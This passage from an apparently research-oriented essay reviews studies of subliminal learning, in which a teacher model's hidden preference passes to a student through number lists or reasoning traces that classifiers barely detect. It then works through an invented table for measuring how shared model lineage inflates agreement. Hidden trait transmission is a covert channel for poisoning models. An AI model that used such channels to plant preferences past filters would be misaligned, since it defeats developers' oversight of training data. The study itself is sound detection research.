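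1. An instruction tells a model that it loves a certain animal, such as the owl. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers.
3. A program discards any output that is not a properly formatted list.
4. The experimenters train a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student trained on lists from a teacher without the instruction.

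The effect can be large. In an example from *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the original model chose the cat in 3.1% of responses and the control student in 2.9%, but the student of a teacher biased toward cats chose it in 91.1%. The bias is hard to detect in the teacher's lists of numbers. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's lists from the control lists, its AUC was 0.53, barely above chance. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the training data consisted of chains of thought, so it is a natural concern for transplants.

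Sharing a base model seems to help traits pass from one model to another. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) cites Cloud and colleagues as reporting stronger effects when teacher and student have the same architecture. But a shared base model may not be necessary for every kind of data. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), Draganov and colleagues passed traits between different base models through ordinary language in a 2025 experiment, although associations with the trait remained in the text after filtering.

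The effect is also unreliable. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced it clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, more weakly in Gemma3-4B and hardly at all in Ministral-8B. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), instructing the teacher in this way passed on a meaningful preference in only one of four models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect depended on LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

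All this concerns training, in which a student adjusts its weights over thousands of examples. A reader in a transplant sees only one trace, and its weights stay the same. Nief and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters. They trained a student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's standard instruction in the prompt. With the same instruction at test time, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of responses, compared with 8.9% before training. Without an instruction, the rate never exceeded 13.1%. Switching off the added matrices at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for the animals they tested this way. The preference was thus stored in what the student had learned, and a reader without such training has no comparable learned preference to activate.

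That doesn't rule out a hidden signal in text that a model reads but isn't trained on. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) comes closer to this case because it uses the animal questions to score both trained students and prompts given to the original model. The direct test for a transplant would be to put a biased teacher's number lists into the context of an untrained copy and of an unrelated model, then ask both for their favourite animal. Lists from an unbiased teacher would be the baseline.

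Subliminal learning could still affect transplants indirectly. If one model was trained on another's output before the experiment, it may have acquired some of that model's preferences, including some that no filter on the output would catch. The two models would then agree more often, whether or not one was given the other's chain of thought.

### Estimating the inflation from a table of writers and readers

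An experimenter can estimate how much shared lineage adds to agreement by choosing a writer and a different model as reader from each of several lineages, then testing every writer with every reader. This invented example has three lineages, A, B and C. Each cell gives the reader's percentage agreement with the writer without the trace, then with it, followed by the lift in percentage points in brackets.

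| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writer A** | 60 → 90 (30) | 52 → 78 (26) | 48 → 72 (24) |
| **Writer B** | 52 → 80 (28) | 58 → 90 (32) | 50 → 76 (26) |
| **Writer C** | 50 → 76 (26) | 48 → 74 (26) | 56 → 84 (28) |

The three cells on the diagonal pair related models. Their averages compare with those of the other six cells as follows:

| | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs | Difference |
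|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the trace | 88 | 76 | 12 |
| Agreement without the trace | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| Lift | 30 | 26 | 4 |

An experimenter who used only related readers would report 88% agreement, 12 points higher than with unrelated readers. Eight points of that gap existed before the readers saw any trace, and the other four come from related readers gaining more from the same text.

Differences in model strength don't bias this comparison, because every writer and every reader appears once on the diagonal and twice off it. A writer whose traces help every reader raises the diagonal and off-diagonal averages equally. In terms of Chen and colleagues' equation, the effects $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ cancel, and the difference in lift estimates the part of $\varepsilon_{ij}$ that depends on lineage.

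The same calculation works on Lu and colleagues' experiment with Gemma and Llama models, using accuracy gains instead of agreement. Same-family pairs gained 2.1 points more than mixed pairs when given a quarter of the solution, 2.2 more when given half, and 0.2 less when given three-quarters. Pal and colleagues could have made a similar comparison among their five readers, four of which descend from Qwen.

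Chance is a serious problem in a table this small. If each lift has a margin of error of 6 points, which is typical for 200 questions, the 4-point difference has a margin of about 4 even if the cells are independent. With only three lineages, there are also just six ways to match writers one-to-one with readers, so the true matching would produce the biggest lift one time in six by luck alone.

The result also depends on the scale, because related pairs start from a higher baseline and have less room to improve. Their average normalised lift is 72%, compared with 52% for unrelated pairs, so normalising turns a 4-point advantage into a 20-point one. Neither scale is obviously right, and a careful report would give both.

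### What such a table cannot separate

The estimate covers only what models in one lineage share and other lineages lack. If all six models learned the same formula from the same medical websites, agreement rises in every cell and the difference stays the same. The measured inflation is therefore probably too low, and data from Kim and colleagues suggest it could be far too low, since unrelated models share so many errors. A model trained on deliberately different text would help, but few are available.

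We also can't tell from the table whether related models agree because of their data, their conventions or their weights, because related models tend to share all three. Some existing models can be used to partly separate these causes. Chen and colleagues' grid includes two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, which share a teacher but have different starting weights. Two models built on the same Qwen base and then trained on different data would provide the opposite comparison. Those two would still share the base's training data, so isolating the effect of the weights would require training models on identical data from different random starting points.

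Conventions of wording are easier to test. An experimenter can have a model from a fourth lineage paraphrase all the traces and then fill in the table again. If the advantage of related pairs shrinks, it probably depended on phrasing. If it doesn't shrink, the related readers may be supplying the same unstated facts, as in the calcium example, which they could still do after a paraphrase. Adding those facts to the traces would test this, because an unrelated reader should then do as well as a related one.

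An answer stated in the trace can hide the effect completely, as probably happens with the full traces in Chen and colleagues' grid. Using partial traces, or removing the answer, partly avoids this. The choice of questions can instead exaggerate the effect, as it may have done in the replication of *Thought Branches*. Drawing the questions at random before any model has answered them removes that bias.
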